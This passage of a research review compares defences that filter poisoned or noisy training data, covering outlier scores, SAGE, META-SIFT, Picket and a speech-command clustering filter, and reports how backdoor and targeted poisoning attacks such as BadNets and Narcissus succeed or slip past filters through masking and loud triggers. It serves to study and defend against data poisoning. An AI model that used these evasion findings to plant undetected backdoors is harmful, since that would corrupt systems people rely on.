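On Spambase, the error with two of the filters stayed the same at every poison rate from 0% to 20%, as one would expect if they removed all the poison. The one-class SVM did worse, perhaps because Paudice and colleagues ran it without the usual transformation of the features, which left it with a flat boundary.

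The MNIST results are more mixed. At 20% poison, the nearest-neighbour filters recovered about 91% of the lost accuracy, but at 5% they recovered only half. The error after filtering was nearly the same at both rates. Paudice and colleagues had tuned the classifier's penalty on complicated rules using data that already contained the attack's starting records. If the filtered classifiers kept that setting, even a perfect filter would have left part of the damage. The unfiltered figure of 39.1% is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 16 points across the splits.

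The local outlier factor performed best of the scores on Spambase and worst on MNIST. With a stricter threshold, at the 90th percentile, it left an error of 15.5% on MNIST at 20% poison. Paudice and colleagues attribute the poor result on MNIST to the difficulty of estimating density from a few hundred records with 784 features.

The trusted set in these experiments was as large as the clean part of the training set. A defender with 200 verified and labelled emails could train on those alone and expect an error of about 11.2%, which no filter beat by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Paudice and colleagues do not report that comparison. Their experiment is good evidence that optimised poison is easy to separate from clean data, but much weaker evidence that filtering is the best use of trusted records. The case for filtering is stronger when the trusted set is far smaller than the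 data to be cleaned.

### Filters fitted on the contaminated data

Razmi and Xiong (2021) tested a filter that needs no trusted data in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*. They simulated a service that retrains its classifier on successive batches. Each of the 60 batches had 100 clean training records, and the attacker usually added up to ten poisoned ones. They fitted the filter on 50 batches, including the poisoned records, and used it to clean the other ten. They then trained an SVM on each cleaned batch.

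Their outlier score uses autoencoders, which are networks that compress a record and try to rebuild it. One network only rebuilds records, and another also learns to predict their labels. The score is

*s* = α · (reconstruction error) + (1 − α) · (classification loss), with α = 0.66.

The reconstruction error is high for records with unusual features, and the classification loss is high for records whose labels conflict with their features. The label-predicting network stops training early, before it can fit the poisoned records. Razmi and Xiong avoid guessing the contamination rate by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores and dropping the records in the higher group.

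Adding optimised poison records equal to 10% of the clean records cut the SVM's accuracy to about 60%. Filtering restored accuracy on the digits 4 and 0 to nearly the original 99%. The results were similar on pictures of clothing, and on photographs of aeroplanes and cars with up to 30% poison.

Two of their findings show that a filter's detection rate can understate or overstate how useful the filter is. A simple centroid filter removed many clean records but still improved the SVM, because missed poison harms a linear SVM more than lost clean data does. In another test, the attack altered features but not labels, and the autoencoder filter missed many of the poisoned records. Accuracy recovered anyway, because the attack had barely changed the missed records and they did little harm.

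Razmi and Xiong chose α after examining how different values performed against the attacks in the study, which gives the filter an advantage in these tests. Their method also splits the scores into two groups whether or not there is any poison, so it would probably discard some records from a clean dataset too.

Liu and colleagues tested Picket on larger tables. The Wine data describe 4,898 wines by 11 measurements, and the classifier predicts whether a wine's quality is above average. The HTRU2 data describe 17,898 possible pulsars, a type of rotating star, by eight statistics, and the classifier predicts which are real. The team trained three downstream models on each dataset: logistic regression, a linear SVM and a small neural network. The back-gradient attack produced separate poison for each model, amounting to 20% of the records. The results are averages over five runs.

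In the main comparison, every filter dropped the 20% of records with the highest outlier scores. Without filtering, the poison lowered accuracy by about six points on average. All the filters recovered some of this loss, and Picket recovered the most. The neural network on Wine had an accuracy of 73.7% without poison and 67.2% with poison and no filter. The one-class SVM raised accuracy to 68.9%, a robust autoencoder to 70.4%, isolation forest to 72.1% and Picket to 73.2%.

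The ranking of the simpler filters again depended on the data. Averaged over the three models, isolation forest nearly matched Picket on Wine (72.5% against 73.1%), while the one-class SVM reached only 69.3%. On HTRU2, the one-class SVM did better than isolation forest (89.0% against 88.1%), and Picket reached 91.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the columns are related differently in the two tables and that each simple filter captures only one kind of relationship.

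The size of the cut matched the contamination rate exactly, which favours the filters. If only 5% of the records had been poisoned, dropping 20% would have removed at least 16% of the clean ones. A second experiment is more realistic on this point. In it, Liu and colleagues set Picket's two thresholds from the histogram of losses:

| Data and downstream model | Unfiltered baseline (%) | After filtering (%) | Clean baseline (%) | Share of loss recovered |
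|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, logistic regression | 68.46 | 75.00 | 75.51 | 93% |
| Wine, SVM | 68.36 | 74.59 | 75.30 | 90% |
| Wine, neural network | 65.61 | 71.33 | 72.04 | 89% |
| HTRU2, logistic regression | 88.10 | 93.44 | 94.35 | 85% |
| HTRU2, SVM | 88.56 | 93.75 | 94.35 | 90% |
| HTRU2, neural network | 87.20 | 92.07 | 92.07 | 100% |

Picket thus recovered between 85% and 100% of the lost accuracy without a fixed quota. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the smaller training set, because neither baseline had any records removed. However, the people who set the thresholds knew that poison was present, and poison that makes up a fifth of a dataset produces a conspicuous peak in a histogram. Both tables contain only numerical data, because the attack cannot handle categories or text.

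### Scores that rank poison as normal

Outlier scores do not perform well in every test. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) used them for a related task, finding a small set of clean records inside a poisoned dataset. Another defence could then use that set as trusted data. They selected the 100 images with the lowest outlier scores in each class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then counted how many of the 100 in the attacked class were clean, and compared this with a random selection.

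The tests used four attacks. One only flips labels. BadNets pastes a small patch on images and changes their labels. Narcissus and Poison Frogs alter images slightly but leave the labels correct. Narcissus does this to plant a backdoor, and Poison Frogs to make the model misclassify a chosen image. The table gives the percentage of selected images that were clean.

| How images were scored | Flipped labels | BadNets | Narcissus | Poison Frogs |
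|---|---|---|---|---|
| random selection | 83.3 | 66.7 | 90 | 90 |
| distance to the class average | 92 | 63 | 90 | 90 |
| distance to a class centre reconstructed from the trained model | 93.3 | 62 | 0 | 72.7 |
| spectral score | 82.7 | 76 | 94 | 87 |
| low loss early in training | 69 | 67 | 82 | 92.4 |
| low influence on the training loss | 72 | 70.3 | 88.3 | 91.7 |

Ten of the 20 results are worse than random selection, though a few only slightly. Every score did worse than random against at least one attack. The zero means that all 100 of the images ranked most normal were poisoned. Narcissus alters images so that a model associates them very strongly with their class, so a class centre reconstructed from a model trained on those images is likely to resemble the poison.

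The score that flags low early loss did badly on flipped labels. Mislabelled images tend to have a high loss early in training, so this score ranks them among the safest. Picket avoids this problem by removing examples with either very low or very high early loss, which helps if the defender does not know which attack to expect.

Zeng and colleagues measured the purity of the selected images and did not train a classifier on the rest, so their table does not show how much accuracy filtering by these scores would recover. Their task also requires only that the lowest scores belong to clean records, whereas a filter has to put poison among the highest scores.

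A method that selects clean data well may still be poor at finding poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues' method, META-SIFT, searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. They report that it selected entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks. *SAGE* later used META-SIFT as a filter by dropping the 1,000 images that META-SIFT ranked as least likely to be clean. This removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, on average.

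Finding trusted data by hand is also difficult. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies to inspect sets of 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors caught about 92% of the flipped labels, but they missed more than 86% of the poisoned images with correct labels. They also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images.

The harm from a few poisoned images missed in the trusted set depends on the defence. One filter, which looks for unusual frequencies in images, caught 99.95% of the poison when all 100 of its trusted images were clean, but 3.11% when one was poisoned. MW-Net, a training method that gives suspicious records less weight, was much less sensitive. With 20 mislabelled images among its 100 trusted ones, its classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, still above the 70% without any defence. The collapse at contamination below 1% that *SAGE*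 cites therefore did not occur in every defence that Zeng and colleagues tested.

### Tests on targeted and backdoor poison

Many other experiments test filters against targeted and backdoor attacks. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the classifier gives the answer the attacker wanted. These attacks barely reduce ordinary accuracy, so any drop in accuracy in these tests is mainly due to the filter.

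*SAGE* assumes that an investigator has verified a few records and found some of them to be poisoned. By default the filter starts from 22 CIFAR-10 images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different image collection turns each image into a list of features. The filter then compares every unverified image *i* with each verified image *j*:

*s*(*i*) = Σ*ⱼ* exp(τ · sim(*i*, *j*)) · *gⱼ* / Σ*ⱼ* exp(τ · sim(*i*, *j*)).

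Here sim measures how similar two lists of features are, τ sets how much the closest matches dominate, and *gⱼ* is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The score is the weighted share of verified images that are poisoned, and the filter drops any image that scores 0.5 or more. The score measures resemblance to known poison, so it is not an outlier score in the usual sense.

The targeted attacks in this test poisoned 500 images, or 1% of the training data. Without filtering, Bullseye Polytope, the most effective attack, made the classifier mislabel the target image as intended in 95–100% of trials. After filtering, it never succeeded in 20 trials per setting. The filter caught an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every targeted setting and removed 1.5–2.0% of the dataset in total.

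The results for another targeted attack, Gradient Matching, are harder to interpret. Filtering cut its success rate from 75–100% to 0–5%, but accuracy also fell by about five points. The removal of images can hardly explain the drop in accuracy, since accuracy fell just as much with a rival filter that removed only 0.4% of the dataset. A third filter, EPIC, removed about 40% of the images but caught only about 60 of the 500 poisoned ones, while removing the same number at random would have caught about 200. Yet the attack succeeded in only 5–10% of trials. Something other than the removal of poison probably contributed to these results, such as a difference in how the experimenters trained the filtered and unfiltered models.

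*SAGE* also reports results for four backdoor attacks, again with 1% of all records poisoned. The three "Wicked" attacks use different triggers but share a method for choosing which images to poison. FLARE, a rival filter, groups images by the internal signals they produce across all of a network's layers and drops the group that looks more stable. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Success, no filter | Success, *SAGE* | Success, FLARE | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, *SAGE* | Accuracy, FLARE |
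|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 13.1 | 4.5 | 95.2 | 92.8 | 53.6 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 27.2 | 7.0 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 55.1 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 46.2 | 10.2 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 45.9 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 49.4 |

Attacks succeed less often with FLARE than with *SAGE*, but FLARE discards so much data that the classifier is wrong about half the time. *SAGE* keeps the classifier useful, though attacks still succeed at rates of 13–46%.

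*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter on a system that recognises spoken commands. The data are 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes. The attacker took about 5,400 recordings of miscellaneous words, added a quiet clap to each, and relabelled them as "left". The filter first trains a network to represent the recordings without using their labels. It sorts the representations into 1,000 clusters and keeps only the recordings that carry the most common label in their cluster. It then uses those recordings to separate the classes more clearly, and clusters the full set again.

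Filtering removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings and 5.5% of the clean ones, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.75% to 0.25%. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.4%, compared with 94.9% for a perfect filter. One in 12 of the test recordings contained the clap, and errors on those account for almost all of the accuracy lost to the attack. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would work against an indiscriminate attack.

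Two older filters failed in the same test. The spectral-signature filter removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the clean recordings, which cut accuracy to 70.8% and left the attack's success rate at 99.5%. Activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups and drops the smaller one, caught only 4% of the poison. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that there was too much poison for these methods to work. Such filters need most of the records in a class to be clean. Poison made up only about 6% of the whole dataset, but it made up about 60% of the "left" class, which had just 3,577 genuine recordings.

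The new filter also failed when the clap was at 50% of its original volume instead of 10%. It caught only 0.02% of the poison, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. A loud clap probably dominates the representation, so the poisoned recordings form their own clusters, in which "left" is the most common label. This resembles the masking that defeats nearest-neighbour scores, and it happened even though the attacker had not tried to evade the filter.

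Even a very high detection rate may not be enough to stop a backdoor. When the trigger was a dog's bark, the filter removed 97.6% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 22% of the time with the 130 or so poisoned recordings that remained. Against one attack on a larger image collection, *SAGE* removed only about half of the 250 poisoned images, but the success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

### The cost of removing clean records

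Most training sets contain no deliberate poison, so a defender who always filters will usually lose good data, and perhaps accuracy, without any benefit. Several of these studies allow an estimate of these losses. With no poison present, the filter that Thebaud and colleagues propose discarded 5.5% of the recordings and reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 93.8%. Removing recordings only from the class with the most suspicious ones kept accuracy at 94.5%, but in one test the filter cleaned the wrong class and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

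In the experiments of Paudice and colleagues, a threshold at the 99th percentile changed the error on unpoisoned data by less than half a percentage point, which is within the variation between splits. At the 90th percentile, the local outlier factor raised the error on MNIST from 3.7% to 4.9%. The stricter threshold did not help against poison. With the fifth-nearest-neighbour score and 20% poison, the error was 7.9% at the 90th percentile and 7.0% at the 99th. The optimised poison scored so high that the looser threshold already caught most of it, and the extra points that the stricter one removed were mainly clean digits.

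On MNIST, the fifth-nearest-neighbour filter raises error by 0.2 points when there is no attack and lowers it by 32 points under an attack with 20% poison. If those were the only two possibilities, filtering would lower the expected error whenever the chance of an attack was above about 0.6%. Against 5% poison, the filter lowers error by only 2.5 points, so the chance would have to exceed about 7%. An attacker who adapted to the filter would shrink these reductions and raise the thresholds.

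*SAGE* found that the make-up of the verified set strongly affects how many clean records a filter removes. The filter removed about 200 clean images when the verified set covered all ten classes equally. With a verified set drawn at random, the filter removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images and in some cases caught less of the poison.

Average accuracy can hide whether filtering removes more clean records from some groups than from others. Liu and colleagues measured this on the Adult census data and a household survey, after corrupting 20% of the records with random or systematic noise and filtering out 20%. For each attribute, they defined the majority as the most common values, added until they covered more than 80% of the records, and the minority as the rest. They subtracted the share of clean majority records kept after filtering from the share of clean minority records kept.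 The table gives this difference in percentage points for random noise.

| Data and attribute | Isolation forest | One-class SVM | Robust autoencoder | PicketNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | −45 | −3 | −3 | −5 |
| Adult, marital status | −31 | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| Survey, ethnicity | −18 | −23 | −8 | −6 |
| Survey, marital status | −5 | −8 | −2 | −14 |
| Survey, age | +7 | −1 | 0 | +2 |

A difference of −45 points means that if isolation forest removed 10% of the clean majority records, for example, it would remove 55% of the clean minority ones. One reason is probably that a single cut can separate a rare value from the rest of the data, which makes records with rare values easy to isolate. PicketNet treated racial groups in the Adult data much more evenly, but its gap for marital status widened from 7 to 25 points when the noise was systematic.

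Across all 12 attributes that Liu and colleagues examined, the robust autoencoder and PicketNet each had the smallest gap about half the time. But the autoencoder's gaps never exceeded 16 points with either kind of noise, while PicketNet's reached 48 points for language. In the poisoning tests, the autoencoder recovered less accuracy than Picket. A defender may therefore have to accept less protection against poison to treat minority records more evenly. The size of this tradeoff is uncertain because Liu and colleagues measured the gaps with ordinary data errors, not poison. They also did not report the downstream models' accuracy for each group, so their results don't show whether the people whose records the filter removed later received worse predictions.

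## Experiments comparing poisoning with random and systematic noise

Most bad records are ordinary mistakes, so a filter meant to catch poison will usually be handling mistakes. Whether the filter is worth running then depends on how much those mistakes harm a classifier and whether the filter can find them.

### Noise of three strengths in five tables

Alongside the poisoning tests, Liu and colleagues corrupted five tables with random and systematic noise. The tables were Wine, the Adult census data, a household survey (Marketing), 12,007 restaurants and 891 passengers of the Titanic. In each run they corrupted 20% of the training records and left the test set clean. A corrupted record kept some of its values, and the noise came in three strengths:

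| Strength | Share of values changed in a corrupted record | Size of the error in a numeric column |
|---|---|---|
| weak | 20% | 1 standard deviation |
| medium | 30% | 3 standard deviations |
| strong | 50% | 5 standard deviations |

For random noise, the experiments added to each number a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and the standard deviation in the table, and swapped each category or text for another value from the same column. For systematic noise, they added the same constant every time and replaced categories and texts by a fixed rule based on the original value and one other column, so the same combination always produced the same error.

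They then trained logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network on each table, with and without filtering, and averaged the results over five runs. Two kinds of noise, three strengths, five tables and three models give 90 comparisons between training on clean data and training on unfiltered noisy data. In 60 of them, accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point with noisy data, and in 16 of those 60 it was slightly higher than with clean data.

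Many of these differences are probably due to chance. The linear SVM's clean baseline on the restaurant data ranged from 67.3% to 71.9% across sets of runs, so a gap of one or two points in that table is weak evidence of a real difference.

Averaged over the 15 combinations of table and model, weak, medium and strong random noise lowered test accuracy by 0.3, 1.1 and 1.5 points, and systematic noise lowered it by 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 points. The exception is Wine, where strong noise substantially lowered the accuracy of the two linear models. The next table gives test accuracy in percent under strong noise, with Picket as the filter.

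| Data and model | Clean | Random, unfiltered | Random, filtered | Systematic, unfiltered | Systematic, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, logistic regression | 74.6 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Wine, linear SVM | 74.7 | 68.1 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| Wine, neural network | 79.4–79.9 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 80.3 | 80.1 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 82.4 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 80.8 |
| Restaurant, logistic regression | 73.8 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
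| Marketing, logistic regression | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Titanic, logistic regression | 78.8 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 |

Over all 90 comparisons, filtering with Picket raised accuracy in 44, lowered it in 45 and left it unchanged in one. It raised accuracy in 25 of the 30 comparisons where noise had lowered accuracy by more than a point. In the other 60 it lowered accuracy in 40, usually by less than a point. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because an unfiltered score that is low by chance makes both the damage from noise and the gain from filtering look larger.

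Every filter discarded a fifth of the training set, which is a clear drawback. Liu and colleagues add that random noise can act as regularization, discouraging a neural network from memorising its examples. They recommend tuning the filter's threshold to the data.

### Whether poison is the most harmful kind

Liu and colleagues conclude that poisoning affects downstream models more than the other two kinds of corruption they tried. They tested all three only on the Wine table, where the result depends on how strong the noise is. In the experiment with thresholds set from the histogram, logistic regression lost 7.1 points and the SVM 6.9 with poisoning. They lost 1.8 and 2.1 points with medium random noise, and 6.0 and 6.6 with strong random noise. For the SVM, the difference between poisoning and strong random noise is well within the variation between experiments.

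Poisoning lowered neural network performance by 6.4 points, and strong random noise lowered it by only 1.6. But the attack is slow to compute, so Liu and colleagues poisoned a network with one hidden layer of 10 units and tested noise on one with two hidden layers of 100. The larger network might also have lost less performance to poisoning, so these figures don't show whether poisoning harms a neural network more than noise does.

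A fifth of the records are bad in all these tests, but the amount of change within each bad record differs. Random noise came close to the effect of poisoning only when it corrupted half the values in every affected record, typically by several standard deviations. Import errors and clerical mistakes seldom do that much damage. A poisoner sets every feature of a poisoned record and also chooses its label, whereas the noise altered only features.

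The effect of corrupted records depends on which ones are corrupted as well as how many. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from noise on this basis. A poisoner has a budget of records and picks the targets, whereas noise has no budget, and chance determines which records are open to tampering as the data are generated. Gupta and colleagues measure the robustness of a prediction by the smallest number of training labels that an attacker must change to overturn it. In one of their examples, relabelling two particular training images as 4s can make a linear classifier classify a handwritten test digit as a 4. Two random relabellings would almost never achieve this, but the attack targets a single prediction, so it does not show the effect on average accuracy.

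On Wine, filtering worked less well against poisoning than against strong random noise. After filtering with the one-class SVM, average accuracy was only 69.3% on the poisoned data, while logistic regression recovered to 74.1% on the data with strong random noise. That noise added errors of five standard deviations to half the columns, which are easy to detect.

### Random flips, chosen flips and optimised records

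Paudice and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by running three attacks on the same splits of Spambase and MNIST, at the same rates, against the same linear classifier. In the first, the attacker flips the labels of training records picked at random. In the second, the attacker flips the labels that will hurt most, by training a classifier on the clean data and choosing the records with the largest squared error once their labels are reversed. The third is the optimised attack from their main experiments, which also changes the records' features.

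The filter used one of the scores from those experiments, the distance to the nearest of 20 random records, with the threshold again at the 99th percentile. These are the test errors on Spambase, in percent, at a rate of 20%:

| Change to the training data | No filter | Filter | Share of the added error that filtering removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.2 | 11.3 | – |
| random flips | 18.0 | 14.9 | 46% |
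| optimised records | 19.5 | 11.6 | 95% |

Without a filter, the attack optimised to do the most harm leaves a slightly higher error than random flips, but the difference is smaller than the variation between splits. With a filter, random flips leave an error 3.3 points higher than the optimised attack does.

The optimised attack works by moving records away from the clean data, and the filter measures that distance. A flipped record is a genuine email with the wrong label, so it stands out among legitimate mail only as much as spam differs from legitimate mail, and the two classes overlap in Spambase.

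In the two-class example, with means at −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1, a filter at the 99th percentile keeps everything within about 2.6 units of the positive mean. A negative record randomly mislabelled as positive lies two units from that mean on average, so the filter removes only about 28% of such records, but it removes every record at −20.

In the example, mislabelled ordinary records hardly moved the boundary, so it does not explain why random flips did so much harm on Spambase. The likely cause is the small training set. The 54 weights were fitted to only 200 emails, with no penalty on complicated rules, and random errors cancel out only over many records. By Angluin and Laird's bound, a flip rate of 20% multiplies the number of records needed by 2.8. The harm from random flips should therefore shrink on a much larger set of emails, unlike the harm from optimised poison.

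The two attacks may also differ in how many correct examples they leave in the training set. Paudice and colleagues describe flipping as a change to records already in the set. If that was done here, flipping made 40 of the 200 correct examples wrong. The optimised attack added 40 records and left the original 200 unchanged.

Paudice and colleagues report the results for the chosen flips only in a plot and a description. Filtering worked on MNIST and had a limited effect on Spambase. This fits the same account, since the flips that cause the largest errors are records deep inside their own class, and a clear 1 labelled as a 7 is far from the other 7s. They conclude that more damaging attacks are easier to detect, and that modelling only the learning algorithm in an evaluation leads to overestimating the optimised attack.

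They also tried a defence made for mislabelled data. It drops nothing, and corrects the loss instead. If labels flip at rate ρ in both classes, it replaces the loss ℓ on a record's stored label *y* by

[(1 − ρ) ℓ(*y*) − ρ ℓ(−*y*)] / (1 − 2ρ),

which on average equals the loss on the true label. Against random flips on Spambase this did worse than no defence at all. A little algebra shows why it could hardly have helped. With squared loss, the correction comes to the same thing as dividing every label by 1 − 2ρ. Without a penalty on the weights, that stretches the classifier's output and leaves its sign, and so every prediction, as it was. Whatever made the results worse must have come from the way the experiment fitted the model, perhaps from gradient descent that stopped early.

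### Why random errors cancel

Suppose a telephone company has 10,000 customers and 2,000 of their bills are wrong. If the errors are random, with a standard deviation of $20, they mostly cancel out, and the average bill is typically off by 9 cents. With ten times as many customers and errors, it would typically be off by 3 cents. If the 2,000 wrong bills instead show the yearly total of $360 rather than the monthly $30, the average is $66 too high, and adding more customers at the same error rate doesn't reduce that error.

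The systematic error also makes the classifier learn a false link between large bills and loyalty, because customers with yearly contracts tend to stay. The classifier then misjudges customers on monthly contracts whose bills really are large.

Systematic noise did no more harm than random noise in the tests of Liu and colleagues for two reasons. They made numeric errors by adding a constant to randomly selected cells, regardless of the label, so the errors created nothing like the link between large bills and loyalty. They also left four-fifths of the records intact. Errors that affected only one class, or only customers with a trait that predicts the label, would be a harsher test.

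Random errors in features do not cancel completely either. Under strong noise, a tenth of the cells in a numeric column receive an error with a variance of 25, which raises the column's variance from 1 to 3.5. A least-squares fit to that column alone would give it 29% of its proper weight, however many records there are. A correlation of 0.9 between two columns would drop to 0.26, so a linear model would be less able to account for their overlap. Wine consists of 11 chemical measurements, many of them presumably related, which is probably why its linear models performed worse under this noise. A neural network can learn to discount a value five standard deviations from the mean, and its performance fell much less.

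Deep networks can tolerate far more than 20% wrong labels. The best-known demonstration is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, still classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, classified 40% correctly. On CIFAR-10, a larger network's accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

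A hundred random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about ten labels, and the one correct label brings the right digit to about eleven. In each small batch of images, the wrong labels pull the network in conflicting directions and, as Rolnick and colleagues put it, "roughly cancel out", while the small effect of the correct labels accumulates.

They then kept 20 noisy labels per correct one but made the wrong labels increasingly favour particular classes. When the noise is spread evenly, the right label appears about three times for every two appearances of each wrong label. Accuracy held up well until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. A deep network can therefore tolerate patterned errors too, until a wrong label outnumbers the right one. Patterned errors reach that point with far fewer bad records than random errors do, because they are not spread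 across other classes. An attacker who can choose both the records and the false label needs even fewer.

In another experiment, they added CIFAR-100 images of other kinds of object with random CIFAR-10 labels, and accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. When they added pure static with random labels, accuracy did not fall at all. An outlier filter would find the static most easily, but removing it would not improve accuracy. By contrast, distance made a mislabelled record more dangerous for the linear models in earlier sections.

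A network can tolerate random labels only if it also has enough correct ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples hurts accuracy more than adding wrong ones. Their experiments added noise to an intact set, so no correct examples were lost, whereas a real labelling error usually takes the place of a correct example.

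### Why systematic noise is harder to find

Systematic errors repeat, so they can mask one another. The table gives the AUROC of two scores under medium noise. The first five rows come from tests on records not used to train the scoring model. Alarm is a dataset of 1,000 records with 36 attributes.

| Data | PicketNet, random | PicketNet, systematic | Robust autoencoder, random | Robust autoencoder, systematic |
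|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Adult | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Restaurant | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Marketing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Titanic | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Alarm | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The largest drops are on Marketing and Alarm. Marketing is entirely categorical, and the way Liu and colleagues generated systematic noise for it makes any score based on reconstruction less effective. Unlike a random error, which the rest of the row gives no reason to expect, a systematic error is determined by the original value and another column. A model that predicts each entry from the rest can therefore partly learn the rule and stop assigning the error a low probability.

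On Wine, PicketNet detected systematic noise more easily than random noise. In a numeric column, medium systematic noise always moves a value by three standard deviations. Medium random noise draws its errors from a normal distribution, and about a quarter of them are smaller than one standard deviation, so the comparison on Wine is partly between large errors and a mixture of large and small ones.

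How hard the noise is to detect is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Systematic noise on Marketing is fairly hard to detect, yet it lowered performance by at most 0.2 points at any strength. Strong systematic noise on Wine lowered the linear models' performance by about four points, and filtering recovered nearly all of that. Weak noise changes little, so it is hard to detect and usually does little harm. Poison does not follow this pattern, because the attacker looks for small changes to the data that have a large effect on the classifier.

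### Errors that nobody planted

Artificial noise may not resemble the mistakes in real tables, so Liu and colleagues also used Food, a table of 3,000 records in which people had marked the errors by hand. Of these records, 30.3% contained at least one error. All four filters did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.55. Liu and colleagues say that the errors had no significant effect on the downstream models, which is true of the SVM and the neural network, but logistic regression fell from 71.6% to 68.7%.

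Dropping the 20% of Food with the highest outlier scores lowered accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations of filter and model. The SVM's accuracy was 71.1% on the unfiltered data and between 65.3% and 68.5% after filtering. Three of the filters helped logistic regression, by about a point at most. On the restaurant and Titanic tables, Liu and colleagues imitated common errors by adding typing mistakes, missing values and numbers ten times too large or too small. Accuracy with clean data and with unfiltered data was also close on these tables, apart from a drop of 1.9 points for logistic regression on Titanic.

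*CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) provides the broadest evidence on ordinary errors. It is a benchmark of 14 real datasets, seven kinds of classifier and five kinds of error. Four of the datasets have outliers. Li and colleagues looked for values more than three standard deviations from the column's mean, values far outside the middle half of the column (the interquartile rule), and values flagged by an isolation forest. They replaced each suspicious value with a typical one, or with one estimated by a statistical program, rather than dropping the record. For each combination, they split the data 20 times and tested whether cleaning made a significant difference, correcting for the large number of tests.

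Of 560 combinations, cleaning significantly improved the classifier in 31%, made no significant difference in 61% and harmed it in 8%. The results varied a good deal with the circumstances:

| Group of combinations | Better (%) | No significant difference (%) | Worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| three-standard-deviation rule | 8 | 90 | 2 |
| interquartile rule | 59 | 38 | 3 |
| isolation forest | 34 | 47 | 19 |
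| nearest-neighbour classifier | 52 | 42 | 5 |
| AdaBoost | 12 | 70 | 18 |
| EEG data | 57 | 41 | 2 |
| Airbnb data | 10 | 87 | 3 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier gained most, presumably because it works directly with distances, which one extreme value can distort. AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, got worse more often than it improved. Li and colleagues could not explain why some datasets gained and others did not, because nobody knows which flagged values were errors.

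When both the classifier and the cleaning method were selected on a validation set, cleaning no longer did harm. It helped in one case out of eight and made no significant difference in the other seven. A defender who picks the best available model may already get most of the benefit of cleaning.

*CleanML* only partly tests filtering before training. Repairing a value keeps the rest of the record, so it should do less harm than deleting the record. Half of the 560 combinations concern cleaning the test data for a model that is already trained, though Li and colleagues report similar findings for both halves. They also evaluated cleaned training data on a test set that had been cleaned by the same method and never verified. If the method wrongly flattens unusual values, it does so in both sets, and the test results don't show the mistake.

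In experiments by Li and colleagues, cleaning wrong labels helped much more often in the test set than in the training set. They flipped 5% of the labels in four datasets, added a fifth dataset with real labelling mistakes, and applied cleanlab, a program that finds and corrects suspicious labels. Cleaning the training labels helped in 19% of combinations and harmed in 22%, while cleaning the test labels helped in 75%. Correcting test labels changes the measured accuracy directly, even if the classifier stays the same. On the dataset with real mistakes, automatic correction made results worse in 9 of 14 combinations, though correction by hand worked better than automatic correction.

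### Gibberish in the training text of language models

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that mostly comes from the web, and some of that text is garbage from broken pages and decoding errors. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such noise in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, small by current standards, on about 8 billion tokens of web text plus enough random tokens to make up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total.

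At 5% noise the model's prediction loss on clean text rose by 0.2%, and at 20% by about 1%. The model's usefulness was tested by training simple linear classifiers on its internal features for four tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Average accuracy was 71.2% without noise, 71.3% at 1%, 71.1% at 5% and 71.3% at 20%. Filtering out the gibberish would not have measurably improved accuracy on these tasks, but it would have saved the computing time spent training on that text.

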